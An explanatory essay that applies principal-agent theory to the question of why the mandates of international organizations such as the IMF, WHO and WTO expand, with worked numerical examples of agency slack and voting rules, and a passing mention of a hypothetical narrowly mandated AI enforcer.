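# Why Mandates Expand: Institutions Seeking Power or Governments Assigning Tasks

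## What a mandate is and what the two explanations claim

Governments create international organizations by treaty to deal with shared problems, such as unstable currencies, epidemics or air safety. The treaty sets out the organization's purpose and some powers. Many organizations later take on work that isn't in the treaty, and scholars of law and politics have long disagreed about why.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is a clear case. Governments negotiated its charter in 1944, and it traditionally concentrated on exchange rates, monetary policy, government budgets and the financial sector, according to Central Banking's *Expanded IMF mandate presents 'serious' challenges, review finds*. By 2024 its Executive Board, which represents the member governments, had endorsed work on many other subjects, including labor markets, social safety nets, health, inequality, demographics and cyber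 risk. *The Evolving Application of the IMF's Mandate* (2024), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, called this "a living list" and noted that the Fund was already adding artificial intelligence and industrial policy. Yet a former senior leader of the Fund told the political scientist Qi Liu that "the mandate of the IMF has not changed" (*The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*). On this view, the Fund had instead changed its list of what counts as "macro-critical", meaning important enough to a whole economy to belong in its work.

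Accounts of how this happened conflict. In 2023 Jay Shambaugh, an under secretary at the US Treasury, said that "the IMF should not be experts on climate issues", and in 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that climate, gender and social policy were crowding out the Fund's core tasks. Both men spoke as if the Fund had expanded its work on its own initiative. But the IMF's *The Chair's Summing Up* (2024) records that when the Executive Directors discussed the evaluation in June 2024, they welcomed its findings that the wider work fitted the legal framework and reflected important needs of the membership. One explanation of such growth is that organizations expand themselves, to gain budget or autonomy or out of professional conviction. The other is that new work keeps coming to them from governments and crises.

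Which explanation is right matters to anyone who wants to keep a mandate narrow. If an institution's overseers drive the growth, restraining the institution does little, because the people pushing for expansion also control the restraints. The same would be true of an AI enforcer, a hypothetical AI system with authority to enforce only a small, fixed set of rules.

### Mandates, principals and agents

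A mandate is an organization's set of authorized tasks and powers. The principal grants this authority, and the agent receives it and acts on the principal's behalf. For most international organizations, the principals are member governments.

*Delegation under anarchy*, by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, defines delegation narrowly, as a conditional grant of authority, limited in time or scope, that the principal can take back. An actor counts as a principal only if it can both grant authority and revoke it. The US Congress is the president's principal when it authorizes the president to write environmental regulations and keeps the right to withdraw that authority, but its power to impeach the president does not make it one. Newspapers, interest groups and courts may strongly influence an agent without being its principals. So when campaigners push an organization into a new field, the case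 cannot be assigned to either explanation without knowing whether they persuaded the governments or bypassed them and went to the staff.

A mandate also has a formal scope, which is what an organization's treaties, charters and resolutions say it may do, and an operational scope, which is what its staff spend their time on. The two can differ widely. The International Atomic Energy Agency exists to deal with nuclear energy, yet Liu, who infers operational scope from job advertisements, estimates that energy takes up only about 60 percent of its staff's work. The rest includes health, the environment and agriculture, where the agency helps develop new seeds with nuclear techniques. At UNESCO, the UN's education and culture body, education has kept the same formal place since the founding, while its share of staff work has declined. Charters alone therefore don't show whether an organization's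 operational scope has grown or shrunk.

### Three routes by which a mandate grows

The plainest way for a mandate to expand is for governments to vote to give an organization a new task, which then becomes part of its formal scope. The United Nations has taken on a great deal of work this way, and its officials call each such decision a mandate. The United Nations' *Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) counts more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and presidential statements adopted since 1946 by its four main deliberative bodies in this field, including the General Assembly. More than 85 percent of mandates contain no provision for review or termination, according to Global Issues' *A mandate for change* (2025).

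On paper, mandates belong entirely to governments. The catalogue note to the United Nations' *Mandate implementation review* (2025), the Secretary-General's final report, describes them as "the property and responsibility of Member States". In practice, staff also influence them, since several UN bodies cite the same mandate to justify separate programmes and budgets. On March 31, 2026, the General Assembly voted 168 to 4 for new measures on how governments create, carry out and review mandates, according to Global Issues' *UN80* (2026). An earlier review, about two decades before, had achieved little.

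Lawyers and officials can also expand a mandate by interpreting its text more broadly, without amending it. International law starts from the principle of attribution, under which an organization, unlike a state, may act only within the powers states have given it. The principle of speciality limits those powers to promoting the common interests for which states created the organization. The doctrine of implied powers loosens these limits considerably.

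The classic statement of implied powers is the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). The General Assembly had asked whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for injuring one of its agents, both for the UN's own losses and on behalf of the victim. The UN Charter does not expressly allow a claim for the victim, but the judges inferred the power from the work the UN does. The UN sends people into dangerous places. A victim's own government may have no legal ground for a claim, or no wish to bring one, and an agent who must rely on that government for protection may lose the independence that the Charter requires. The judges concluded that the UN held the power "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties", and cited a 1926 opinion on the International Labour Organization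 as precedent.

Hackworth (1949), in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth*, accepted that the UN had an implied power to claim for its own losses. But he wrote that "Powers not expressed cannot freely be implied", and he saw no need to imply a power to claim for the victim's losses, because the victim's own state could still bring that claim in the usual way. He and the majority disagreed about what an implied power must be necessary for. Hackworth allowed only what an organization needs in order to use a power that the text expressly grants. The majority asked what the organization needs in order to do its job, which can be interpreted far more broadly than a list of powers.

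Peacekeeping showed how elastic a mandate could be. In the 1950s the UN began to send armed peacekeepers abroad, and "there's nothing in the charter about that", the legal scholar Guy Fiti Sinclair remarked in Victoria University of Wellington's *Nation building and the making of modern states* (2017). The International Court of Justice had to decide whether the costs counted as ordinary UN expenses, which the General Assembly could divide among the members. Opponents argued that only the Security Council could deal with paying for peace and security. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962) the court ruled by nine votes to five that spending on the operations in the Middle East and the Congo did count. It tested the spending by its relation to the UN's purposes, which range from international peace to economic, social, cultural and humanitarian goals. It also treated what governments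 had accepted in past budgets as evidence of what the Charter permitted, since the Assembly had provided for unforeseen costs of keeping the peace every year since 1947.

In 1993 the World Health Organization's (WHO) assembly of member governments voted to ask the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons would be illegal, given the effects on health. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the court declined to answer because the question fell outside the WHO's powers. The judges held that the WHO may prepare for those effects and treat them, but that its work does not depend on whether the use is lawful, because the effects are the same either way. Otherwise, any specialized agency could claim authority over the legality of a weapon merely by showing that the weapon affected its goals. The judges added that a proper majority vote cannot make a decision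 valid if it lies beyond an organization's powers, so the WHO did not gain the wider mandate even though most of the voting governments had wanted it.

Few expansions reach a court. Sinclair (2015), in *State Formation, Liberal Reform, and the Growth of International Organizations*, argues that organizations gain powers through practice, argument and reinterpretation, without treaty amendment, more often than people usually acknowledge. Lawyers came to treat founding treaties as something like national constitutions, which officials and judges reinterpret as circumstances change, and this comparison brought in ideas of necessity and emergency. Sinclair (2017), in *To Reform the World*, traces the process through the start of technical assistance at the International Labour Organization, UN peacekeeping, and the World Bank's turn in the 1990s to how its borrowers govern themselves. According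 to Sinclair, the participants in each case justified the new powers as necessary for building modern states on a broadly Western model.

Sinclair grants that many organizations have not grown. The thesis fits neither explanation well, since it holds that states and organizations continually reshape each other. Because it interprets how people made sense of expansion, it is better evidence of how a new power becomes respectable than of who wanted it first.

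The remaining route is for managers to change what staff do each day, which requires neither a vote nor a legal argument. Managers cannot rewrite the charter, but they decide whom to hire and what to put in the job description. In 2024 the Asian Development Bank, whose original task was reducing poverty, advertised for an agriculture economist to work on "climate-smart" food systems and climate resilience. One such post has little effect, but a few hundred would change what the bank does. An IMF interviewee told Liu that new climate economists were filling the hiring pipeline and that the Fund was no longer taking on traditional macroeconomists.

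These routes combine in practice. At the IMF, managers hired staff to work on the new subjects, officials stretched the word "macro-critical" to cover them, and the Board endorsed the result. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that the strategies on newer areas such as climate and gender came from "relatively condensed and ad hoc processes". An Australian Treasury paper that Liu quotes identified the weakness of a test like macro-criticality: "virtually every aspect of an economy can be said to be macro-economically relevant".

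### Two causal claims

The route by which a mandate expands does not reveal whether governments or staff caused the expansion. Staff may have drafted the resolution that governments vote for, and a manager may be hiring climate economists because a finance minister asked for them.

Agent-driven expansion is growth that the organization starts and serves its own aims, while principal-driven expansion is growth that governments start by assigning or demanding new tasks. Both explanations are claims about what would have happened under different conditions. If the IMF's climate work was agent-driven, the Fund would not have taken it up without managers who were interested in the subject. If it was principal-driven, the Fund would have stayed out until governments assigned or demanded the work, however much its economists wanted to do it.

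The two accounts also predict different patterns of change. Liu points out that if states are in control, an organization's scope should change only after explicit instructions or a formal redesign. If staff are autonomous, scope should follow their norms and technical preferences, so organizations with similar staff facing the same problem should change in roughly the same way, and should presumably keep expanding after governments lose interest. The Asian Development Bank now calls itself the region's climate bank, while the Islamic Development Bank, which has a similar core mandate, gives climate less attention. This difference is evidence against a purely staff-driven account, though perhaps not strong evidence, since the two banks may employ different kinds of people.

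Public argument tends to apply one explanation to every case. Some critics see international organizations as "institutional Frankensteins" that have escaped their restraints, as Hawkins and colleagues put it, and others see them as too obedient to powerful governments. Hawkins and colleagues themselves think control over these organizations varies by degree, much as it does over bureaucracies at home. Even for the IMF alone, it is hard to choose between the two explanations. The widening of its work was "overburdening staff" under a tight budget, according to the IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director on the Independent Evaluation Office Report* (2024). That would be odd if the organization were seeking its own comfort, but the managers who choose new work are often not the people who have to do it.

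### Who proposed it, whom it served, who could have stopped it

The question "who drove the expansion?" is hard to answer partly because it combines three questions: who proposed it, whose interests it served, and who could have stopped it. Each can have a different answer.

A former senior member of the Caribbean Development Bank's staff told Liu that the staff and many member states wanted more projects with the private sector, but Canada was not interested, and the idea had great difficulty reaching the agenda. Canada did care about gender, and the bank has done more and more work on it. If this one person's recollection is accurate, a list of who proposed what would be badly misleading, because the proposals that advanced were the ones Canada was willing to back. Similarly, another interviewee recalled that the United States resisted when IMF leaders wanted to take up work on vaccines.

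Having the power to stop something is also different from using it. A government that lets new work go ahead may approve of it, may not have noticed it, or may lack the votes to reverse it. Interests are even harder to identify, because the same expansion can suit both the institution and its member governments. Climate work gives the Asian Development Bank's managers a prominent role, and it gives Japan, the bank's most influential member, a way to promote low-carbon technology in the region.

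Cases like that belong in a separate category, anticipatory expansion, in which an organization grows without orders in the direction it expects powerful governments to reward. Staff propose the growth because it serves their interest in money, attention and worthwhile work. It also serves the powerful government's priorities, so the government that could stop it usually has little reason to. Liu argues that this is the normal pattern, based partly on interviews with 14 staff members who between them had worked at 11 organizations. Most of them said the initiative came from senior managers who were watching where their most important member state was heading.

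This view has trouble explaining the American complaints about the IMF. Shambaugh spoke for the Biden administration, which favored international cooperation on climate, so the Fund had apparently guessed Washington's priorities correctly and still received a reprimand. Liu answers that staff expand further than governments want because they seek attention and resources, while governments also care about which organization does which job. That is plausible, but a theory that can explain both reward and reprimand is harder to disprove. If Liu is right, a complaint of mission creep is also poor evidence that an organization is out of its governments' control, because the government complaining may be the one the staff were trying to please.

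## How delegation leaves an organization room to act on its own

Principal-agent theory is the standard way to work out whether anyone could have stopped an organization from expanding, and what they would have had to give up to do so. Scholars first used it in economics and the study of domestic politics, and Hawkins and colleagues applied it to international organizations in 2006. The theory starts from the observation that anyone who hands a task to someone else gets help with it but loses some say over how it gets done.

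### What governments gain and what they give up

Governments delegate authority to an organization when acting alone or cooperating without one works badly. The organization may have expertise that national ministries lack, or governments may need an outsider to settle disputes and hold them to their treaties. Hawkins and colleagues expect delegation to become more likely as these benefits grow, and less likely when governments want different things or when the voting rules don't match the real distribution of power.

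Hooghe and Marks (2014) found that members delegate more to organizations that cover a broad range of policy, but are less willing to pool authority in them by letting some governments outvote the rest. If a wider mandate brings more delegation, one expansion could make the next one easier. But the study compares organizations at a single point in time, so it can't show whether breadth or delegation came first.

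How much an agent can do depends partly on its discretion, the room for choice that the principal deliberately leaves. A principal that grants discretion sets a goal and lets the agent choose the means. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a commander who can order a lieutenant to take a hill and leave the tactics open, or can order a frontal assault at noon. Autonomy is the range of independent action left after the principal has put its controls in place. An agent can have a lot of discretion but little autonomy. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, for example, could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for particular results.

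An agent may use its autonomy to help its principal or to do things the principal doesn't want. Such unwanted action is called agency slack, and it has two forms. Shirking means putting in as little effort as possible. Slippage means moving policy away from what the principal prefers and toward what the agent prefers, and it includes expansion that an agent drives against governments' wishes. An agent can do both at once, and Bessent accused the IMF of both.

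Even when the agent is loyal, the principal still has to negotiate terms and check the work. Hawkins and colleagues count the resources this takes, along with the damage from slack, as agency losses.

### How far an agent can expand

Suppose a single number measures an organization's scope. The principal wants 0, meaning no work beyond the original task, and the agent wants 10. Each point above 0 makes the principal worse off by 1 unit. The principal can always force scope back to 0, but doing so takes money, staff time and political effort worth 3 units.

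If the agent expands to 2, the principal loses 2 by putting up with it and 3 by correcting it, so it puts up with it. If the agent expands to 5, correction is the cheaper choice, and scope goes back to 0. The agent can do this arithmetic too, so it expands to 3 and stops. (At exactly 3 the principal is indifferent, and the example assumes that it does nothing.)

The organization is doing 3 units of work that its principal never wanted, yet no one punishes it, and relations between the two may look good. A lack of conflict is therefore weak evidence that governments are satisfied.

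Cheaper monitoring leaves the agent less room to act on its own. Suppose that 2 of the 3 units spent on correction go to finding out what the agent is doing and 1 goes to intervening. If new reporting rules cut the cost of finding out to 0.5, correction costs 1.5 and the agent stops at 1.5. The principal benefits even if it never corrects anything, because the agent knows the principal could. But the principal also has to count the cost of producing reports every year, whatever they contain.

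| Arrangement | Cost of correcting the agent | Scope the agent chooses | Yearly cost of reports | Principal's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting rules | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Reports that cost 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Reports that cost 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |

When the reports are expensive, the principal would do better to accept the original expansion, so a government that tolerates some mission creep may be making a sensible choice.

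Real agents don't know exactly how hard it would be for their principal to correct them. A cautious agent might stop at 2, while one that misjudges its principal might go to 4 and provoke a response. Open clashes over a mandate would then come mostly from misjudgments or from governments changing their minds.

### What each form of control costs

Governments can control who works for an organization by lending it their own officials, vetting its recruits or paying only for particular posts. This sacrifices some of the independence and experience that made the organization worth having. Governments can also refuse to fill posts, as several US administrations did at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, treat this as a punishment for slippage, since Washington argued that the judges of the WTO's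 Appellate Body were making up their own rules. Leaving the Appellate Body without judges prevents it from overreaching, but also from hearing appeals, including American ones.

Monitoring takes two forms. In routine auditing, which political scientists call a "police patrol", inspectors examine the agent's work whether or not anyone has complained. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit does this for 28 UN bodies. Audits take up the time of inspectors and staff, and the inspectors are also agents who need supervision. Under a "fire alarm", the principal waits for outsiders to complain. This takes the principal little effort, but outsiders complain only about what hurts them, and a group that gains from an expansion will keep quiet about it. Information alone is also not enough to control an agent. *Regaining control of errant agents?* compares slack at the European Commission and the World Health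 Organization (WHO), and argues that governments' ability to regain control also depends on how fragmented the organization is and whether they can credibly threaten sanctions.

Procedural checks, such as vetoes and requirements for advance approval, prevent unwanted action but can also block useful action. When Arab oil producers imposed an embargo in late 1973, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of industrialized countries, administered an oil stockpile that could have eased the shortage. Releasing the oil required unanimity, and France and the United Kingdom withheld their approval. This case comes from *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (Johnson and Urpelainen 2012), a study of how officials at existing organizations help design new ones.

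Budget cuts can work if the principal can do without what the money buys. In the early 1980s, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) was planning an ambitious body to fight pollution in the Caribbean. The United States, which supplied about a third of UNEP's $40 million budget, thought the agency was exceeding its role. The Reagan administration proposed ending the contribution but eventually reduced it instead. UNEP's officials stayed in the negotiations, but governments vetted their proposals closely, and the 1983 convention lacked the specific targets the officials wanted. Such cuts also threaten work that the government values.

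The most thorough remedy is to change the organization's charter or rules, but governments have to agree on the change, and some may like the rules as they are. After the oil embargo, OECD members considered dropping the unanimity rule, but that change also required unanimity, so they created a separate organization, the International Energy Agency. International institutions "change slowly and rarely die", as Johnson writes in *An Abdication of Global Governance?*, so governments often have to live with a poor design for a long time.

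In *The governor's dilemma*, Abbott, Genschel and colleagues identify a drawback common to all these tools. Tight control prevents an agent from developing and using its abilities, so a principal that insists on control risks getting poor work. But a competent agent is hard to control because the principal depends on what it contributes. Because governments delegate to get competence, the organizations most useful to them also tend to have the most room to expand.

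### Which organizations show slack

Heldt and colleagues looked for the features that go with slack, using 23 reports by the Joint Inspection Unit on 16 UN bodies. They counted the World Tourism Organization twice, before and after a reorganization, which makes 17 cases. Slack is hard to observe directly, so they inferred it from governments' reactions: hiring an outside evaluator, setting up a monitoring committee, cutting the budget or cutting staff. They counted a case as having slack if the reports described two such reactions or heavily stressed one. Eleven of the 17 cases met this test.

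The researchers then compared four features of each body: who controls hiring and promotion, how much access outside groups have, how widely managers spread authority inside the secretariat, and how vague the mandate is. They expected dispersed authority to make slack more likely because a director-general can then blame subordinate units. Two combinations were associated with slack, and in both the secretariat controlled staffing. In one, outside groups also had wide access, as at the WHO and the International Labour Organization. In the other, authority was also dispersed and the mandate was vague, as at the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD. Together, the two combinations account for nine of the 11 cases.

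Control of staffing stands out in the scores. Slack appeared in ten of the 11 cases where the secretariat had more control over staffing than member governments did, but in only one in six where governments had more control. The World Tourism Organization is a useful comparison because its mandate was equally vague before and after its reorganization. Governments had more control over its staff afterward, and its slack score fell from the maximum to a low level.

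A vague mandate by itself made no visible difference to slack, which appeared in five of the eight cases with vague mandates and six of the nine with precise ones. This suggests that drafting a charter carefully may not prevent expansion, though the scoring is open to argument. For example, the WHO counts as having a precise mandate, although its constitution sets the goal of the highest possible level of health for all peoples.

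Two organizations did not fit the pattern on staffing. Donor governments strongly influenced hiring at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime because they earmarked their money, but slack appeared anyway. The office came from a 1997 merger of two bodies that was never fully completed, which left many duplicate units to blame when things went wrong, and only a few member governments had any influence over its staff. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) controlled its own hiring but showed little slack. Its management was highly centralized, and it relied heavily on short contracts, issuing 6,477 in the year to June 2001. People on such contracts may not stay long enough to adopt the secretariat's outlook.

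The measure detects slack only after governments have reacted, a serious weakness that Heldt and colleagues acknowledge. The agent in the numerical example, which expands to 3 and provokes no response, would score zero. Governments also cut budgets for reasons unrelated to slack, and the scores combine shirking with slippage. The findings are therefore better evidence about when governments and secretariats come into conflict than about when mandates grow.

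### Why officials get to design new organizations

Johnson and Urpelainen found that governments sometimes give more discretion to officials who disagree with them, although a principal should presumably give such an agent less. This happens when governments need officials from existing organizations to help design a new one. These officials know how such bodies work, but if they take part without making much effort, the governments are no better off than if they had designed the new body alone.

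If the officials are fairly content with how things are and expect the new body to take over some of their work, they lose a lot by making a real effort. They also gain less from it the further their wishes are from the governments'. Discretion to shape the new body to suit themselves can make the effort worthwhile. Johnson and Urpelainen describe this as a way to "sweeten the pot".

The main example is the creation of UNAIDS, the joint UN program on HIV/AIDS. By the early 1990s the WHO and five other organizations each had an AIDS program, and the WHO's program had raised $37 million in a single year. Donor governments had at first supported this growth, but in 1993 they demanded one body to replace the separate programs. All six organizations objected. The donors threatened to cut off their AIDS funding, but the threat wasn't credible, because no government could replace the agencies' knowledge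 and contacts. The donors gave way and let a committee of the six design the new body. Its members secured a permanent seat on the new body's board for each of their organizations, while governments had to rotate through 22 seats. They also reserved places for civil society groups, which no UN governing board had done before.

The agencies knew more than the donors and also had power over them. The Global Governance Programme at the European University Institute criticizes principal-agent theory for treating delegation mainly as a problem of information, when competent agents also have power over those who rely on them. By 1990 the WHO had agreements for AIDS programs in 155 countries, and it could have used those connections to obstruct anything the donors imposed.

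When officials have less to lose, governments don't need to give them discretion to get their help, even if the two sides disagree. The OECD's staff helped design the International Energy Agency, but they needed no special inducement because they shared the governments' frustration and kept their existing jobs. UNEP's officials wanted a stronger Caribbean program than the United States did, but they would have worked hard on it anyway, so the United States could restrict them without losing their help.

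Johnson and Urpelainen also examined the origins of 180 randomly chosen organizations. Officials from existing bodies helped create about 65 percent of them. Governments created 64 percent of the organizations that needed little expertise, mostly political forums, on their own, but only 23 percent of the highly technical ones. This difference supports the claim that governments turn to officials for expertise, but it doesn't test the more surprising claim about disagreement, which rests largely on the UNAIDS case.

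Johnson (2016), in *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations*, reports that organizations designed with officials' help are less likely to give governments vetoes and other formal controls. In *Are states losing control to IOs?*, a review of Johnson's book on the subject, Busby (2015) reports that a body officials designed with little or no government input is 46 percentage points less likely to face oversight meetings at least once a year. In the numerical example, fewer controls would raise the cost of correction. If that cost rose from 3 to 6, the agent could expand to 6.

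Johnson concludes that governments are losing control, but Busby is unconvinced. Governments can still cut an organization's funding, turn to other organizations or replace its leaders. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria gave civil society and private companies an even stronger place on its board than UNAIDS had given them. Yet when the fund's own auditors reported in 2011 that recipients had diverted modest sums, the board, under American pressure, forced the executive director to accept a new general manager. The director resigned, and a former head of the US government's AIDS program took over. Johnson agrees that governments try to regain control, and cites their growing use of earmarked funding. Formal insulation seems to make an organization harder to control, but not impossible, so it protects expansion best when governments don't care very much about it.

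The World Food Programme shows how hard it is to combine these findings. Johnson lists it among the organizations with more insulation from governments, yet Heldt and colleagues found no sign of slack there. Its staff may have done what governments wanted. Or governments may have disliked some of its work but had no easy way to respond, in which case the measure would have shown no slack.

### What the theory has to assume

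The result in the numerical example depends on the agent wanting 10. If it had wanted 0, it would have stayed at 0 even if correction had cost 100. Principal-agent theory shows how far an organization could expand without being stopped, but it doesn't explain why the organization would want to. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have to specify what principals and agents want, and that agents may be selfish or altruistic.

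The same scope can therefore have different causes. An organization might end up at 3 because it wants 10 and correction costs 3. It might want only 3, with correction so costly that no one could have stopped it from going further. Or the principal might want 3 and have assigned the work, which is principal-driven expansion with no slack. A change in the cost of correction can help to separate these cases. If the cost falls slightly, the first organization reduces its scope, while the other two stay where they are and still look the same from outside.

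Using the theory to argue that organizations expand themselves requires separate evidence of what their staff want, and staff don't always want to expand. UNEP's officials pushed for a bigger Caribbean program than the United States would accept, while officials at the six AIDS agencies tried to prevent the creation of a new organization and protect their existing programs. Johnson and Urpelainen had to establish these preferences from the history of each case before their model could predict how much discretion governments would give.

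## Why an organization with several masters is harder to control

The agent in the numerical example faced one principal with one view of how much work the organization should do. The staff of international organizations rarely do. In the early 2000s the WHO had 192 member governments and the WTO had 146, and they disagreed about what the staff should do. Staff can sometimes expand an organization's work well beyond what most members want, because the members can't agree to stop them.

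### Collective and multiple principals

*Who delegates?* (Lyne, Nielson and Tierney, 2006) compares different models of the principal in development aid. *Delegation Success and Policy Failure* (Tierney, 2008) precisely defines the two ways an agent can have several masters.

A collective principal is a group that has a single contract with an agent and whose members must agree before they can instruct it. The UN Security Council was the collective principal of the weapons inspectors it sent to Iraq. No member could hire, instruct or dismiss the inspectors alone. If such a group can't reach a decision, the existing arrangement continues, including the agent's instructions.

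When an agent has multiple principals, each has its own contract with the agent and can reward or punish it without the others' consent. The European Commission answers to both the Council of Ministers, which represents governments, and the European Parliament. The Parliament once used its power of censure to force out the whole Commission, without needing the Council's permission.

Whether an organization has one master or several depends on procedure, and little on how much the masters disagree. The economists Bernheim and Whinston (1986) treat a company's shareholders as a single principal even when they disagree about its goals, because company procedures guarantee a collective decision on managers' pay. A brand manager who answers to both the marketing and the finance vice president has two principals, even if the two get along well.

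A government can share the role of principal with other governments and also be a principal in its own right. It votes on the WHO's regular budget as one member of an assembly, but it can also pay separately for a program it likes.

An obedient agent can look rebellious when observers mistake one member for the whole principal. In late 2002 the United States wanted the Security Council to authorize force against Iraq, which required nine of 15 votes and no veto. A finding by the inspectors that Iraq was in breach of earlier resolutions would have helped to win those votes. Washington pressed hard for such a finding but had very little effect on the reports, and some analysts concluded that the inspectors were incompetent, biased or corrupt. Tierney replies that the inspectors worked for the Council, which had not adopted Washington's view. Hawkins and colleagues, including Tierney, had earlier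 cited the same pressure as a sign that the inspectors had little autonomy. The later reading seems better, since the pressure did not give Washington control over the reports.

### Delegation chains

Governments are themselves agents. Voters choose a government, which appoints a representative to an organization's executive board. The board supervises the organization's head, who directs the staff. Everyone in the middle of this chain is an agent of the people above and a principal of the people below. The voters and the board are also collective principals, so disagreement within either group can block a change.

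Small losses at each link can add up. If each of the four links passes on 90 percent of what the people above wanted, only about 66 percent reaches the staff. Real losses don't have to multiply this way, since a board may correct a minister's mistake. A long chain also makes it harder to tell what a government wants. A health minister may vote for a program that the same country's finance minister would refuse to fund, and staff who deal mainly with the health ministry will hear only support.

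### Three governments and one organization

Suppose three governments share an organization, and measure its scope from 0 to 10 as before. One government wants 0, another 4 and the third 10, and each prefers outcomes closer to its own ideal. The staff want 9 and have already expanded the scope to 9. To isolate the effect of voting, assume for now that correcting the staff takes no effort or money.

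If overruling the staff requires unanimity, their choice of 9 stands. The government at 10 votes against any cut, because a cut takes scope further from what it wants. Any other level between 0 and 10 would have been just as safe for the staff, because the government at 10 would block every move down and the government at 0 would block every move up.

If a majority is enough, the governments at 0 and 4 vote together for a cut, and scope moves to 4. It stays there because the government at 4 would join the one at 10 to reject anything lower and the one at 0 to reject anything higher, so the middle government decides the outcome. If it again finds correction worthwhile only when scope is more than 3 units from what it wants, it will accept anything up to 7, so the staff gain some room even under majority rule.

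Unanimity frees the staff only when the staff can act first. Suppose instead that scope starts at 2 and the staff need approval for any change. Under unanimity, the government at 0 blocks every increase, so scope stays at 2. Under majority rule, the staff can propose 6. The government at 10 prefers 6 to 2, and the government at 4 is no worse off at 6 than at 2, so assume it agrees. If the governments can amend the proposal, they will change it to 4.

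| Who has to win the vote | Outcome under unanimity | Outcome under majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, to reverse staff who have already expanded to 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Staff, to get approval for expanding from 2 | 2 | 6, or 4 if governments can amend |

Unanimity produces both the highest and the lowest scope in the table because it protects whatever happens when a vote fails. To judge how free an organization's staff are, one therefore has to know whether they need permission to act, not just whether the organization works by consensus. Cortell and Peterson, in *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, reach much the same conclusion without numbers. They expect staff to have the most independence where they can act without approval and only a very broad agreement can overrule them. Where fewer governments control the decision, staff have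 to rely on persuasion.

The example leaves out bargaining over other subjects. A government that wants 10 might accept a cut in exchange for help on trade or security, so real vetoes are less absolute than the one in the example.

### How staff used disagreement at the WHO and the WTO

The WHO's assembly gives each government one vote and decides important questions by a two-thirds majority. After 1960, African, Asian and Latin American countries, the main recipients of the organization's technical help, had that majority. Staff who wanted to enter a new field could ally with these countries over the objections of those that paid most of the bills. In this way the WHO issued guidelines on quality control in drug manufacturing in 1970, despite American opposition, and adopted a code on marketing breast-milk substitutes in 1981, despite opposition from the Reagan administration. Cortell and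 Peterson concede that the available evidence can't show whether the staff were decisive. The developing countries stood to benefit and might have voted for the work anyway.

The staff had more freedom in reporting disease, because they could publish information and advice without a vote. In 1970 Director-General Candau announced a cholera outbreak that Guinea's government had refused to report, and acknowledged that the WHO's regulations did not allow him to do so. In the late 1990s the secretariat began using non-governmental sources to look for outbreaks, a practice governments formally approved only in 2001. During the SARS epidemic of 2003 it warned travelers to avoid Hong Kong, Toronto and other places. China and Canada complained, but no vote could have withdrawn the advice. That May the assembly unanimously asked the director-general to keep using unofficial reports and to issue alerts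 when necessary.

At the WTO, a ruling by the Appellate Body took effect unless every member agreed to reject it, including the government that had won. In 1997, the judges let St. Lucia bring a private lawyer to a hearing about bananas. The United States and others disliked the decision, but St. Lucia would never have voted to overturn it. The judges also decided that they could accept written arguments from campaign groups and other outsiders. Most members objected, and Mexico's representative pointed out that the treaty's negotiators had considered this idea and left it out. But the United States and a few others supported the judges, so the decision stood.

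The WTO's ordinary secretariat, about 550 economists, lawyers and other staff, worked under the same consensus rule but had very little independence. It needed members' approval before it could change anything, so a single objection could stop it. This contrast within one organization is the best evidence for the pattern in the table, although Cortell and Peterson offer their cases as illustrations and say they can't isolate the effect of each rule.

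The consensus rule did not fully protect the judges. In November 2000 they published a procedure for outsiders to submit arguments in a case about asbestos. Members called a special meeting, and its chair told the judges to use "extreme caution". The judges then rejected all 17 submissions made under the new procedure. Nobody had overruled them, but they apparently feared for their standing with the governments whose disputes they settled. The consensus rule itself later worked against them, because it let the United States alone block new appointments.

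Cortell and Peterson (2006), in *Dutiful agents, rogue actors, or both?*, treat the SARS warnings and the outside submissions as exceptions. Even staff who could defy their organization's members usually did roughly what the members intended.

### When the agent is divided too

The WHO's internal divisions, as well as its voting rules, make it hard to control. In *International organizations as collective agents*, Graham studied the WHO's efforts to improve health systems between 1982 and 2008 and argues that such fragmentation weakens each of the principals' main controls: oversight, staff screening and sanctions. The WHO has a headquarters in Geneva, six regional offices and about 150 country offices. Governments in each region choose their own regional director, so the full membership can't credibly threaten to dismiss one. The WHO's external auditor resigned when the African office refused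 to give her the information she had asked for.

An instruction from the assembly may therefore reach Geneva and go no further. This can produce unwanted growth, but it can also hinder growth that governments have ordered. Fragmentation makes it harder both to limit an organization and to expand it, so it isn't evidence that the staff want to expand.

Heldt's *Regaining control of errant agents?* compares the WHO in the 1990s with the European Commission during the Greek debt crisis. In May and June 2015, the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, began discussing short-term loans with the Greek prime minister that eurozone governments opposed. With Dutch and Finnish support, Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, objected that the Commission had exceeded its mandate. He proposed a separate administration to take over much of the Commission's role. According to Heldt, governments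 could regain control because their finance officials already received regular reports on the loan programs, the Commission's staff reported to a single department in Brussels, and the threat to reduce the Commission's powers was credible.

Governments tried more ways to control the WHO, but with less success. They cut its regular budget and sent health money through other organizations. UN inspectors evaluated the WHO three times after 1991, but its secretariat agreed to carry out only about a third of their suggestions. The permanent staff shrank from 4,693 in 1991 to 3,846 in 1998, then grew to 6,233 over roughly the next 15 years.

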